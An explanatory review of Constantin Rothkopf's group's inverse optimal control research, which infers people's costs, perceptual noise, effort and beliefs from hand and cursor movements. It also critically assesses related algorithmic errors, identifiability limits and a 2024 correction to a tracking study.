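# Constantin Rothkopf's inverse optimal control: inferring goals, beliefs and noise from human movement

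## Before 2021: measuring perception and goals through movement

Inverse optimal control is a family of statistical methods for inferring the goals, beliefs and limitations that would make a person's actions the best available choice. Constantin Rothkopf's group at the Centre for Cognitive Science of the Technical University of Darmstadt applies it to human movement. From a recording of hand or cursor movements, the group tries to infer what the person wanted, how much effort they were willing to make, what they believed about the task, and how noisy their senses and muscles were. The work grew out of the measurement of perception and the mathematics of movement control.

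### Measuring perception with choices

Psychophysics, the measurement of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, dates from Gustav Fechner's *Elemente der Psychophysik* of 1860. Its standard experiments ask a person to make the same kind of judgment hundreds of times. In a two-interval forced choice, for instance, a person sees two spots of light, one after the other, and says whether the second was to the left or right of the first. When the offset is tiny, people answer almost at random. Experimenters measure how precisely a person sees by how quickly the answers improve as the offset grows.

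Signal detection theory turns such answers into a measurement. It assumes that a stimulus produces an internal response with bell-curve noise added, and that the person decides by comparing this response with a criterion. In a task to detect a faint light, someone who is eager to say "yes" will catch more of the lights, but will also report more lights that were never there. A researcher who counts both hits and false alarms can separate the person's criterion from their sensitivity, d′. This sensitivity is the distance between the average internal responses with and without the light, divided by the spread of the noise. When the task is to judge position, the offset at which d′ equals 1 gives an estimate of the perceptual uncertainty σ, the spread of the noise in the target's sensed position.

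The method is reliable but slow. In *3D motion*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, Bonnen (2018) estimates that it yields roughly one bit of information per second, and observes that few people besides authors and paid volunteers will spend "hours in the dark answering a single, basic question".

### Measuring perception by tracking

Kathryn Bonnen and colleagues proposed a faster method in 2015, in a paper that the dissertation reprints. They reasoned that someone who can judge where a target is should also be able to point at it, and should point less accurately when it is harder to see. In their experiment, a blurred blob of light moved through flickering visual noise on a random walk, taking 60 steps a second, and the observer followed it with a mouse cursor for 20 seconds at a time. The blobs came in six widths with the same total amount of light, so the wider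 ones were fainter and harder to locate. Three of the authors served as observers. Each tracked every width for 400 seconds, which gave 24,000 samples per width. For comparison, each also made 4,860 forced choices about the position of the same blobs.

As the blobs got wider, the cursors followed later and less exactly. To turn this into a value of σ, Bonnen and her colleagues used the Kalman filter, the best running estimate of a hidden quantity in a linear system with Gaussian noise. For a target on a random walk it has a simple form:

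x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ₋₁ + K (yₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the noisy observation at time t, x̂ₜ is the estimate of the target's position, and the gain K sets how far each observation moves the estimate. K depends on the ratio of σ to the size of the target's steps. If σ and the spread of the steps are both one pixel, K settles at about 0.62, and the estimate moves 62 percent of the way to each new observation. If σ is ten pixels, K falls to about 0.10. Most of what looks like movement is then probably noise, and the estimate trails behind the target.

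Engineers normally use the filter to compute estimates from observations. A researcher can't see a person's observations, but knows the target's path and can treat the cursor as the person's estimate. Bonnen and her colleagues therefore ran the filter in reverse, searching for the σ that made the recorded cursor path most likely.

For each observer, the resulting values correlated with the forced-choice values at 0.98 or better across the six widths, but they were about ten times too large. The correlation could be high despite this error because multiplying every value by the same factor does not change a correlation.

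Part of the excess arises because the two tasks measure uncertainty over different lengths of time. Each blob in the forced-choice task stayed on the screen for 15 frames, and the observers could average over them, whereas the tracking analysis gives the uncertainty for a single frame. When Bonnen and her colleagues shortened the presentations to one frame, the forced-choice thresholds roughly doubled, which would cut the discrepancy to about a factor of five. They also compared people with an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the image. After allowing for the same human inefficiency in both tasks, they found that tracking was still about twice as noisy, and they suspected that the motor system added the extra noise.

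Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, give a more general explanation. The Kalman filter describes only perception. It leaves out the variability of repeated hand movements, a person's preference not to follow every small movement of the target, and mistaken beliefs about how the target moves. All three affect the cursor's path, but σ is the filter's only free parameter, so when a researcher fits the filter to that path, their effects are absorbed into the estimate of σ.

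### A model with both an eye and a hand

The natural repair is a model in which estimating and acting are separate operations. The simplest one that can be solved exactly is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) model, which has linear dynamics, squared costs and bell-curve noise. It consists of two equations for the world and a cost function:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise

yₜ = H xₜ + noise

cost = the sum over time of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ

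The state x contains everything that matters for the task, such as the positions of the target and the cursor. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the person's action u changes it. The person has access only to the observation y, and H determines which parts of the state appear in it. Q sets the penalty for bad states, and R sets the penalty for effort. For tracking, Q can be chosen so that xᵀQx is the squared distance between cursor and target, and R can be a single number.

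The optimal behavior then has two parts:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + B uₜ + K (yₜ − H x̂ₜ)

uₜ = −L x̂ₜ

The estimator gain K again determines how strongly each observation corrects the estimate, and the control gain L translates the estimate into an action. In the tracking example, if R is zero, the best action closes the whole estimated gap at every step. If the squared gap has a weight of 1, the best action closes half of the estimated gap when R is 2 and a third when R is 6.

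A cursor may trail its target because the person sees poorly, which makes K small, or because the person is saving effort, which makes L small. Tracking estimates from an analysis that includes K but not L will therefore understate how well a person sees when that person is saving effort.

In the LQG model, one can calculate K and L separately. K depends on the dynamics and the noise but not on the costs, and L depends on the dynamics and the costs but not on the noise. This is because the noise has the same size whatever the person does. No action makes the next observation sharper or the next movement less predictable, so the person gains nothing by acting differently to learn more, and the best estimate is the same for every goal. With squared costs, the remaining uncertainty only adds an amount to the expected cost that the current action cannot change, so the person can do no better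 than to treat the estimate as the truth. Control theorists call this the separation principle. Every action still depends on perception through x̂.

### Noise that grows with the movement

The assumption of constant noise doesn't hold for real muscles, which are noisier when they produce more force, as when a vigorous throw misses. Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, cites measurements in which the standard deviation of muscle force rises in proportion to the average force. In vision, errors in judging a position similarly grow with its distance from where the eyes are looking. Such noise is called signal-dependent, or multiplicative.

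In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert based a theory of movement on the fact that stronger motor commands are noisier. When people reach for something, the speed of the hand rises and falls in a smooth bell shape. Earlier theories could reproduce this only by adding a penalty for jerkiness to the cost function, without a good reason why the brain would minimize it. Harris and Wolpert required only that the movement end as precisely as possible. Abrupt movements need stronger commands, which add more noise, so the most precise movement is a smooth one. However, their theory fixed all the commands in advance and made no use of what the person sees and feels during the movement.

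Todorov added that feedback. His model keeps the LQG equations but adds noise proportional to u to the movement and noise proportional to x to the observation. It also includes internal noise, which acts directly on the estimate x̂. In experiments, when people keep looking at a stationary object out of the corner of the eye, their errors in judging its position level off well above zero. Without internal noise, the model's errors would eventually shrink to zero.

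Separation fails in this model. A stronger command now makes the hand's next position less certain, so the choice of L affects which K is best, and the harm done by that uncertainty depends in turn on how well the estimator can deal with it. Todorov's solution is to alternate. Starting from a guess at K, the algorithm computes the best L by working backward from the end of the movement, then computes the best K for that L by working forward, and repeats until neither changes. (The derivation relies on the estimates being unbiased, which, as Damiani, Anzai and colleagues later found in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise*, does not hold.)

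Todorov's main illustration is a simulated reach in which a one-kilogram mass has to travel 10 centimetres in about 0.3 seconds and stop. As in real reaching, the simulated hand's speed followed a bell-shaped curve, and there was a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Over 10,000 simulated reaches at each duration, slower movements ended closer to the target. When he replaced the signal-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average strength, slower movements ended farther away, which is good evidence that the kind of noise matters and not just the amount.

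### From assumed costs to inferred ones

Todorov's model is a forward model, which computes movements from costs that the modeler has to supply. In the simulated reach, the cost function added the squared distance from the target at the end, the squared remaining velocity times a weight, the squared remaining force times another weight, and a small penalty for effort. Todorov set the velocity and force weights to 0.2 and 0.02 so that the terms would have similar sizes, without using measurements of a person.

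*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) describes how researchers usually worked. They assumed a cost function, computed the optimal controller, simulated movements, and took the resemblance to real movements as a sign of how close to optimal people are. When the simulated and real movements differ, it is hard to tell why. People may not move optimally, or the assumed cost function may be wrong, and Todorov warned that approximations in the solution can make the cause even harder to identify. A good match is also inconclusive, because it doesn't show how far the cost function's weights could change before the match broke down.

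Inverting the model turns the question around. The researcher takes the costs, and if need be the noise levels and beliefs, as unknown parameters θ, and asks how probable the recorded movement would be under each setting. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over settings:

p(θ | x₁, …, x_T) ∝ p(x₁, …, x_T | θ) p(θ)

The result is an estimate with a margin of error. Straub and Rothkopf point out that if effort played no part in what someone did, the estimated effort cost should be near zero. Optimality also becomes an assumption instead of the hypothesis being tested. The method infers goals from behavior by assuming that people do as well as they can given their own costs and possibly false beliefs. Almost any behavior can look optimal under some cost function, so an inverse method needs other checks, such as whether it recovers known parameters from simulated data and whether it predicts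 behavior better than the alternatives.

The likelihood is the difficult part because a person acts on y and x̂, and the researcher records neither. The researcher is therefore uncertain about the person's estimate of the world, which is itself uncertain. Each recorded position depends on the entire movement up to that point through a chain of unobserved beliefs.

Ten years earlier, Rothkopf had worked on a simpler version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent pursues from what it does. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treats an agent's actions as statistical evidence about its preferences. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × value), where the value is the total reward it could expect if it took that action and acted optimally afterwards. An agent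 with a large η nearly always takes the best action, and one with an η of zero picks at random. By inferring η together with the rewards, they could recover an agent's preferences accurately even when it was bad at satisfying them. The companion paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, extends the method to several tasks or several demonstrators. It also calls the exponential rule "rather awkward and hard to justify", and offers an alternative in which the researcher states beforehand how far the behavior is likely to fall short of the optimum. It lists the study of what motivates people in behavioral experiments as one possible use. But the agents in both papers know exactly what state they are in, and a single quantity has to cover every kind of imperfection, so the methods could not distinguish a shaky hand from a blurred view or a careless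 choice.

Telling these apart requires a model that represents each one separately, as Todorov's did. By 2021 other researchers had inverted the plain LQG model, but most of them assumed access to quantities that a behavioral experiment does not record, such as a person's observations or gains. According to Schultheis and colleagues, nobody had yet inverted a model in which noise grows with the signal.

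## 2021: inferring the costs of a movement whose noise grows with its size

Suppose the noise in a movement has a standard deviation of 10 percent of the movement's size. A movement of 20 units then has a standard deviation of 2 and a variance of 4. Two movements of 10 units cover the same distance, but each has a variance of 1, so the total is 2. A person who wants to end up in the right place therefore has a reason to make several small movements instead of one large one, even if they don't mind the effort.

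If the noise were constant, splitting the movement would make it noisier, because every movement would add the same variance whatever its size. A constant-noise model can still explain the splitting, but only through something else, such as the effort penalty. That penalty is squared, so it is 400 for one movement of 20 units and a total of 200 for two movements of 10. A researcher who fits such a model to a cautious person may conclude that the person dislikes effort.

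The control gain L shows how complete the confusion can be. Take the last step of a one-dimensional movement, with a weight of 1 on the squared distance from the target. In Todorov's model the best gain is then

L = 1 / (1 + R + c²)

where R is the cost of effort and c is the size of the noise relative to the command. Someone who doesn't mind effort at all (R = 0) but whose noise is half as large as the command (c = 0.5) should close 80 percent of the gap. So should someone with no such noise and an effort cost of 0.25. Their average movements are identical, and a researcher can separate them only by knowing c or by looking at how much the movements scatter.

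Schultheis and colleagues therefore inverted Todorov's model, in which noise and effort are separate quantities. In all their examples they supplied the dynamics and the noise levels and inferred only the costs. They reasoned that researchers often have good models of a task's mechanics and of people's noise, but usually understand the costs least. In principle, the same likelihood could also be used to infer the dynamics and noise levels. The method requires linear dynamics and squared costs, although the group later extended its approach to non-linear systems.

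### Following a belief from outside

Of the quantities that the researcher cannot record, Schultheis and colleagues first eliminate the commands u and the observations y. Substituting −L x̂ₜ for the command and H xₜ plus noise for the observation in the equations for the state and the estimate gives

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ − B L x̂ₜ + noise

x̂ₜ₊₁ = K H xₜ + (A − B L − K H) x̂ₜ + noise

This is one linear system that describes both the world and the person's belief about it. The first line shows how the belief moves the hand, and the second shows how the observation corrects the belief toward the true state. The roboticists Jur van den Berg, Pieter Abbeel and Ken Goldberg had already stacked the two equations this way to plan robot paths, but with constant noise. Schultheis and colleagues added the noise that grows with the command and the state.

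The belief remains hidden, so the researcher keeps a running estimate of it as a bell curve with a mean and a variance. This method, called belief tracking, uses the bell curve in place of the whole recorded history.

To score one setting of the costs, Schultheis and colleagues compute K and L with Todorov's algorithm, then go through the recording one step at a time. A one-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates a step. The hand is 10 units from the target, L is 0.5, and the only noise in the movement is 10 percent of the command. From the movement so far, the researchers estimate that the person believes the distance is 10 units, and this estimate has a standard deviation of 2.

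The researcher first predicts the next position. The expected command covers half of the believed distance, so the hand should end up 5 units from the target. This prediction has a variance of 1.26, of which 1.00 comes from the researcher's uncertainty about the belief, because an error of 2 in the belief becomes an error of 1 in the command. The other 0.26 is motor noise.

Schultheis and colleagues approximate the distribution of the next position with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. The exact distribution is not Gaussian, because the size of the noise depends on a command that is itself uncertain, and the product of two Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian.

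Suppose the hand ends up 4 units from the target. The bell curve gives this position a probability density of 0.24, which is the step's contribution to the likelihood. If a lower effort cost had raised L to 0.6, the predicted distance would have been 4 and the density 0.30. This step is therefore weak evidence for the lower cost.

The researcher also revises the estimate of the person's belief. With L at 0.5, a movement of 6 units would fit a believed distance of 12, but motor noise may explain part of the excess. Allowing for both possibilities, the researcher estimates the believed distance at about 11.6 units, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The algorithm combines this correction with the step to the person's next belief, then repeats the process. It works like a Kalman filter in which the hidden quantity is the person's belief and the noisy observation is the person's movement.

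Multiplying the densities over all steps and all movements gives the likelihood of one cost setting. A program then searches for the setting with the highest likelihood, starting from ten random points so that it doesn't settle on a poor local solution. Each new setting requires new values of K and L, and computing them took about a second on an ordinary computer for the reaching task. The result is a single best value for each cost. Schultheis and colleagues note that their likelihood could also be used with Bayes' rule to compute the full distribution over costs, but they did not do this.

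Motion trackers often record only position, while the state in a reaching model also includes velocity and force. The researcher is then uncertain about both the true state x and the agent's belief x̂, so the bell curve covers the two together, and each recorded position updates both. Schultheis and colleagues tried this on 20 simulated reaches of 30 time steps each. They could follow the simulated agent's beliefs about its position, velocity and acceleration quite closely from noisy positions alone.

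### Tests on simulated movements

The main test uses Todorov's reaching task, with unknown weights on effort, final velocity and final force. The weight on missing the target stays fixed at 1, because only the ratios between the weights affect behavior. Schultheis and colleagues simulated 100 reaches for each of many combinations of weights, inferred the weights from the reaches, and repeated this ten times.

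They measured the error on a logarithmic scale, where it averaged 0.027. If the logarithms are natural ones, that means the estimates were typically within about 3 percent of the true values. An ordinary LQG model without signal-dependent noise had an error of 1.766, or roughly a factor of six. (The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. With base 10, all of these errors would be larger.)

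That first comparison somewhat favors the method, since the ordinary model lacks most of the noise in the data. Schultheis and colleagues also tried an ordinary model with constant noise at the average level of the simulated movements, which a researcher with real data would not know. Its error was 0.702, about a factor of two. The model therefore needed the noise at the right moments as well as in the right average amount. The method itself received the true noise levels in these tests, and this result shows how far off the inferred costs can be when a researcher supplies the wrong noise levels.

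The Gaussian approximation seems to introduce little error in this task. Schultheis and colleagues compared it with 10,000 simulated reaches using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.0016 for their approximation and 6.05 for one that held the noise constant at its average level and so overstated the variability early in the movement.

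Recording only position made the estimates worse, but not equally so for all three costs:

| Inferred cost | Error with the full state recorded | Error with position only |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Velocity at the end | 0.021 | 0.11 |
| Force at the end | 0.031 | 0.26 |

Yet reaches simulated with the less accurate costs had almost the same positions as the original reaches. Schultheis and colleagues suspect that the task is ambiguous because different penalties on velocity and force lead to nearly the same path. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether one can in principle distinguish two parameter settings from the data.

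Schultheis and colleagues ran two further tests to check that the method works beyond reaching. The first used a model of saccades, the rapid jumps of the eye from one point to another, from Crevecoeur and Kording's *Saccadic suppression as a perceptual consequence of efficient sensorimotor estimation* (2017). The model explains why people see poorly around the time of a saccade. The strong command to the eye muscles creates noise, and visual signals arrive with a delay, so for a short while the brain can't relate what it sees to where the eye is pointing and does best to give vision less weight. Schultheis and colleagues simulated 100 saccades for each of 20 values of the effort cost and recovered the values closely, apart from a few outliers.

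For the second test they generated 2,000 random control problems, each with a five-dimensional state and two directions of movement with separate effort costs. The estimates were again generally close to the true costs, so the success with reaching does not depend on special features of an arm.

### A monkey's reaches

The only real movements in the paper come from a rhesus monkey. In an experiment that Robert Flint and colleagues published in 2012, the monkey moved its hand from the center of a workspace to a target and held it there for a reward. Schultheis and colleagues used only the horizontal component of the reaches to the target on the right. The recordings contained only positions, so they applied the version of the method that also tracks velocity and acceleration. The likelihood had a clear peak for each of the three costs, and reaches simulated with the best values looked much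 like the monkey's.

This shows that the method runs on real recordings, but it is weak evidence that the inferred costs are right, because nobody knows the monkey's true costs and the position-only simulations had already shown that similar paths can come from different costs, especially the cost of force at the end of the reach. Schultheis and colleagues also did not report whether their model predicted the monkey's reaches better than a constant-noise model. According to their appendix, they used the same model as for the simulated reaches, so the hand's mass and the noise levels apparently came from Todorov and not from measurements of this animal. Although the title refers to the human sensorimotor system, the paper contains no human data.

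### An error in the underlying algorithm

Because the method takes K and L from Todorov's algorithm, a mistake there can carry over into the inferred costs. Damiani and colleagues found in 2024 that the algorithm wrongly assumes that estimates are unbiased, i.e. that when the person estimates a distance of 10, the true distance is 10 on average. A burst of noise can push the estimate far up while the hand hardly moves. Very large estimates are partly the product of such bursts, so the true value tends to be less extreme.

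The bias is largest when there is internal noise. Lowering K guards against noisy observations, but internal noise enters the estimate after K has been applied, so a lower K does not block it. Lowering the control gain L does help, because the controller then acts less forcefully on the estimate. The best L therefore depends on the noise, and estimation and control are no longer separate problems, even if all the noise in the model is constant. Todorov's algorithm mostly does not account for this dependence. In a one-dimensional test, its control gains hardly changed as the internal noise increased.

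Damiani and colleagues dropped the assumption of unbiased estimates. They calculated the expected cost of any set of gains from the means and covariances of the state and the estimate, then adjusted all the gains in small steps to reduce it. They tested this on Todorov's reaching task, with internal noise added to the estimate of the hand's position. When internal noise made up about 10 percent of the total, the new gains cut the cost by up to 90 percent. The simulated hand also moved more slowly and varied less from one reach to the next.

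This setting is harsher than the 10 percent figure makes it sound. The reach is 15 centimetres long, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres disturbs the estimate at every 10-millisecond step. A benefit of 90 percent is therefore not a good guide to how wrong Todorov's gains would be for an ordinary person.

The criticism also does not affect most of the 2021 results. Damiani and colleagues found that without internal noise, Todorov's algorithm still converges to the best gains. The estimates remain biased, but their errors are uncorrelated with the estimates, and this weaker condition is enough. The general equations of Schultheis and colleagues include internal noise, but most of their tests apparently do not. They took the reaching task from Todorov, whose version had no internal noise according to Damiani and colleagues, and they used the same model for the monkey. The eye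 model of Crevecoeur and Kording has noise in the command and in the visual signal, but none in the estimate.

It is less clear whether the random problems included internal noise. The text of the 2021 appendix lists it among the randomly drawn quantities, but the formula next to it covers only the constant noise in the movement and the observation. Even if the problems did include internal noise, they could not have exposed the error, because Schultheis and colleagues used Todorov's algorithm both to simulate the behavior and to interpret it. The simulated agents would have made the same mistake that the analysis assumed.

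Real people might not make that mistake. Someone with a lot of internal noise may have learned to move cautiously because of it. Todorov's algorithm would then predict a larger L than the person has, and the fit would probably compensate with a higher effort cost. Caution would look like a dislike of effort, as it does in a constant-noise model.

In principle the repair is simple, because belief tracking works with any K and L, but the obstacle is computing time. On the reaching task, the stepwise search of Damiani and colleagues took about four hours, while their implementation of Todorov's algorithm took a few minutes. Anyone inferring costs has to compute new gains for every setting they try. Damiani and colleagues also derived a version about as fast as Todorov's, but they had not yet extended it to multi-dimensional tasks with signal-dependent noise, the tasks the 2021 method is for.

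### When the dynamics are unknown too

Schultheis and colleagues also took the matrices A and B as known. Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, asked what a researcher can learn when both the dynamics and the costs are unknown. Their intended application was brain activity, for which nobody has a reliable model of the dynamics. Their controller is simpler than Todorov's because it observes its own state perfectly, so it has no belief to track, and because the noise is constant. The researcher's measurements of the system are still noisy and incomplete.

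If the task has no end point, L stays the same throughout, and the state follows

xₜ₊₁ = (A − B L) xₜ + noise

The researcher can estimate A − BL from the recordings, but not A, B and L separately, however long the recordings are. For example, suppose one person has an effort cost of 2 and closes half of the gap to a target at every step. A second person handles an object that drifts a fifth of the way to the target by itself at every step, and closes another 30 percent of the original gap. Half of the gap remains in both cases, so the recordings look the same. But if both people put the same weight on the squared gap, the second person's effort cost is about 2.8, almost 40 percent higher than the first person's.

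Geadah and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the ambiguity. The first is to study tasks with a deadline, because L then changes as the end approaches and each step gives the researcher another equation. The researcher could then work out both the dynamics A and the state costs Q, provided that B and R are known and the final state has the same penalty as earlier ones. The second is to measure the commands as well as the states, which provides separate information about L, although different combinations of Q and R can still lead to the same L. Geadah and colleagues illustrated these results with numerical examples and did not analyze real recordings.

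The ambiguity does not affect the simulated reaches of 2021, which had a deadline and known dynamics. It matters more for the monkey. If its arm responds to commands differently from Todorov's one-kilogram mass, the inferred costs may partly reflect that difference.

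## 2022 to 2026: estimating perception, effort and beliefs from target tracking

Nobody could check the costs that Schultheis and colleagues inferred for the monkey, but experimenters can partly check what they infer from target tracking. They program the target's motion, so they know its dynamics exactly, and they can measure one hidden quantity, the perceptual uncertainty σ, separately with a forced-choice task. Bonnen and colleagues had already collected tracking and forced-choice data from the same three people. Straub and Rothkopf reanalyzed these data in 2022 to see whether the two estimates of σ would agree more closely with a better model of the person.

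They went back to the LQG model with constant noise, which they consider adequate for judging positions on a screen. They computed a full probability distribution over the parameters, whereas the 2021 paper gave a single best value for each cost.

### Four models of a person following a target

Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each of which extends the one before it:

| Model | What it adds | Free parameters |
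|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | An estimate of the target's position | σ |
| Optimal actor | A hand that moves the cursor | σ, σₚ, σₘ |
| Bounded actor | A cost of effort | σ, σₚ, σₘ, c |
| Subjective actor | Possibly false beliefs about the target | σ, σₚ, σₘ, c, σₛ, σᵥ |

In the Kalman filter model, the cursor's position is the person's estimate of the target's position. In the optimal actor model, the person has to move the cursor to where they think the target is, and their only aim is to keep it on the target. They see the cursor with an uncertainty σₚ, and their movements vary randomly around the intended ones with a spread of σₘ, the action variability.

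The bounded actor also has a cost, c, on the squared size of each command, so it follows the target more slowly. One reviewer disliked the name because nothing in the model is bounded. Straub and Rothkopf kept it as a reference to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which people reason as well as their limited abilities allow.

The subjective actor can be wrong about how the target moves. Each step of the real target is independent of the previous one. The subjective actor may believe that the steps are larger or smaller than they are (σₛ), and that the target also has a velocity that changes gradually (σᵥ). After a few chance steps to the right, someone who believes in a velocity expects the target to keep moving right and may overshoot. The likelihood uses the true dynamics for the target's motion and the believed dynamics to compute the person's gains K and L.

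### Why lag is not enough

Suppose the steps of the target's random walk have a variance of 1. Anna has blurry vision, with a noise variance of 2, but doesn't mind effort. Her best estimator gain K is 0.5. Ben sees perfectly but has an effort cost of 2, which makes his best control gain L 0.5. If the target jumps by 8 units and then stays still, both cursors are on average 4 units away after one step, 2 after two and 1 after three.

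The two cursors differ in their jitter. Each of Anna's observations is wrong by a random amount, and half of that error goes into her cursor, so it keeps wandering around the stationary target with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Ben's cursor moves smoothly to the target and stays there.

But a shaky hand causes jitter too. If Ben's hand adds noise with a variance of 0.5 to every movement, his cursor and Anna's follow exactly the same equation, and no amount of tracking under these conditions would tell them apart. The match is exact only because Anna has no effort cost and a perfectly steady hand, and Ben has perfect vision. Still, the example shows why a researcher would want to vary how visible the target is, since a fainter target should be harder to see but should not make the hand any shakier.

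A reviewer pointed out that false beliefs create another ambiguity, because K depends on how large the person expects the target's steps to be, not on their actual size. Anna's K of 0.5 would also be right for someone with a noise variance of 8 who believes that the steps have a variance of 4, so K alone can't distinguish the two cases. Straub and Rothkopf replied that the two people would still receive different observations, because the scatter of the observations depends on σ but not on the belief. In this example, the person with the larger σ would have twice as much jitter. They had originally run their simulations with the bounded actor, so to support their answer they repeated them with all six parameters of the subjective actor.

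### Tests on simulated people

Straub and Rothkopf drew 200 random settings of those six parameters, simulated tracking with each, and inferred the parameters from the simulated paths. With two minutes of tracking, the 95 percent interval for σ ran from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value on average. For comparison, they cite simulations by Schütt and colleagues in which 800 forced-choice trials, or about 20 minutes, gave an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value. They conclude that tracking is at least ten times as efficient as forced choice.

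These intervals measure precision assuming the model is right. If real people differ from the model, more data will narrow the intervals without necessarily moving them closer to the truth.

In another simulation, Straub and Rothkopf tested how fitting the wrong model affects estimates of σ. They simulated bounded and subjective actors with 20 different combinations of effort cost and action variability, and fitted all four models to each. The bounded and subjective actor models gave estimates scattered around the true value. The optimal actor model, which has no effort cost, overestimated σ, and the Kalman filter, which has no action variability either, overestimated it more. This confirms that effort and motor noise can inflate estimates of σ, as Straub and Rothkopf had proposed, but not that these account for all of the inflation in real people.

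### Three people at six contrasts

For the real data, Straub and Rothkopf estimated a separate σ for each of the six blob widths but assumed that a person's effort cost, action variability and uncertainty about the cursor were the same for all six. They also shifted the cursor recordings by 12 time steps, or a fifth of a second, to remove the reaction delay, as Bonnen and her colleagues had done.

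The subjective actor described the tracking much better than the Kalman filter did. Correlating the target's velocity with the cursor's velocity at a range of delays gives a curve that shows how strongly and how late a person responds. Curves from the simulated subjective actor had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, compared with 0.61 for the Kalman filter.

Straub and Rothkopf also compared the models with the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data and takes into account that models with more parameters fit more easily. The subjective actor model had the best score for all three people, by enormous margins that a reviewer thought implausible. The models treat motor noise as independent from one frame (about 17 milliseconds) to the next, but much of the variability in movement comes from planning and probably lasts longer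 than one frame. Counting thousands of related errors as independent evidence exaggerates the differences between models.

Straub and Rothkopf agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and that the true differences might be smaller. They argued that the ranking should hold because all four models make the same assumption. That seems likely for the comparison with the Kalman filter, because the subjective actor matches the response curves much better. But the reviewer had also asked whether correlated noise would change the estimates of σ, and their reply did not address this. It might change them, because a slow drift of the hand lasts for many frames, as does an error in the person's estimate of the target, so the model could wrongly attribute the drift to poor vision.

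For two of the three people, the fitted model included a false belief that the target had a velocity. For the third, this component was close to zero. The people never reported such a belief, and the experimenters did not try to change it. The model also lacks inertia, because a command changes the cursor's position directly. A hand that is slow to stop could therefore produce overshoots that the model can explain only as a mistaken belief. The evidence for the effort cost is stronger. Straub and Rothkopf report that adding it made the largest difference in the model comparison, while adding the beliefs made a smaller one.

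### How close the estimates are to forced-choice values

The main check on the method is whether σ from tracking agrees with σ from forced choices. To compare them, the forced-choice value must be converted twice. In a two-interval forced choice, the person compares two noisy observations, so the spread of the difference is √2 times the spread of one observation. Dividing by √2 gives the uncertainty for a single presentation. If the person averages perfectly over the 15 frames of a presentation and the noise in each frame is independent, the noise falls by a factor of √15, so multiplying by √15 gives the uncertainty for a single frame. For example, a forced-choice value of 1 becomes 0.71 and then 2.74.

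In the original paper, σ from the subjective actor was on average 1.20 times the forced-choice value at the five higher contrasts, which is close to agreement. In June 2024, however, Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, reported that their code had multiplied by √2 where it should have divided. All the forced-choice values had been twice as large as they should have been, so all the ratios had been half as large:

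| Model and contrast | Original ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective actor, five higher contrasts | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| Kalman filter, five higher contrasts | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Subjective actor, lowest contrast | 2.20 | 4.40 |
| Kalman filter, lowest contrast | 2.93 | 5.87 |

Straub and Rothkopf wrote that the correction did not qualitatively change any of their conclusions. The error did not affect the fits to the tracking data, and the subjective actor's estimates are still closer to the forced-choice values than the Kalman filter's are. But with the corrected numbers, the subjective actor removes only a little over two-fifths of the Kalman filter's excess over the forced-choice value at the higher contrasts, down from almost three-quarters.

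In the previously published data, which come from three people, the method's estimates are more than twice as large as the perceptual thresholds. The abstract of the corrected paper still states that the method "recovers the perceptual thresholds" in both simulations and these data, but this is accurate only for the simulations. The estimates' correlation with the thresholds in the real data is above 0.88 for both models, but it doesn't favor the new method because the Kalman filter does equally well. In *Continuous psychophysics*, Burge and Bonnen (2025) review ten years of such experiments and describe tracking estimates as often tightly correlated with traditional ones or approximately equal to them. For these three people, the estimates are correlated with the traditional thresholds but not approximately equal to them.

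Even the corrected ratio depends on the assumption of perfect averaging, under which thresholds for a single frame would be √15, or about 3.9, times as high as those for 15 frames. Bonnen and her colleagues had found that they were only about twice as high. Using that measured factor instead of √15 would raise the subjective actor's ratio from 2.39 to between four and five. However, the tracking models also assume independent noise in every frame, so √15 is arguably the fairer conversion.

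### Where the remaining difference could come from

Traditional methods don't always agree with one another either. Straub and Rothkopf cite a review by Yeshurun and colleagues, who found that the results of forced-choice and yes-or-no tasks often differ by more or less than signal detection theory predicts. In an earlier draft, they compared their own discrepancy, then 1.36, with two hearing studies from that review, which had deviations of 1.5 and 0.8 times the prediction. After a reviewer called the studies' relevance "dubious at best", Straub and Rothkopf removed the numbers but kept the general argument. That argument is weaker now, because a ratio of 2.39 is well outside the range they had cited.

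The same reviewer complained that the draft described the tracking estimates of Bonnen and her colleagues as ten times too large, although Bonnen's group had reduced the discrepancy to about a factor of two. Straub and Rothkopf removed the references to an order of magnitude. The reviewer had also pointed out that the new ratio of 1.73 for the Kalman filter agreed with the earlier factor of two, but the two no longer agreed after the correction.

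The lowest contrast is a special problem. Another reviewer suspected that people "give up" when the blob is very hard to see, and asked whether this would make the method unsuitable for measuring thresholds. Straub and Rothkopf conceded that the effort cost might vary with contrast, and also proposed that the visual system combines signals over a longer time when the contrast is low. They noted that the discrepancy did not occur in simulated data, but it could not have occurred there because the simulated people had the constant effort cost that the analysis assumes.

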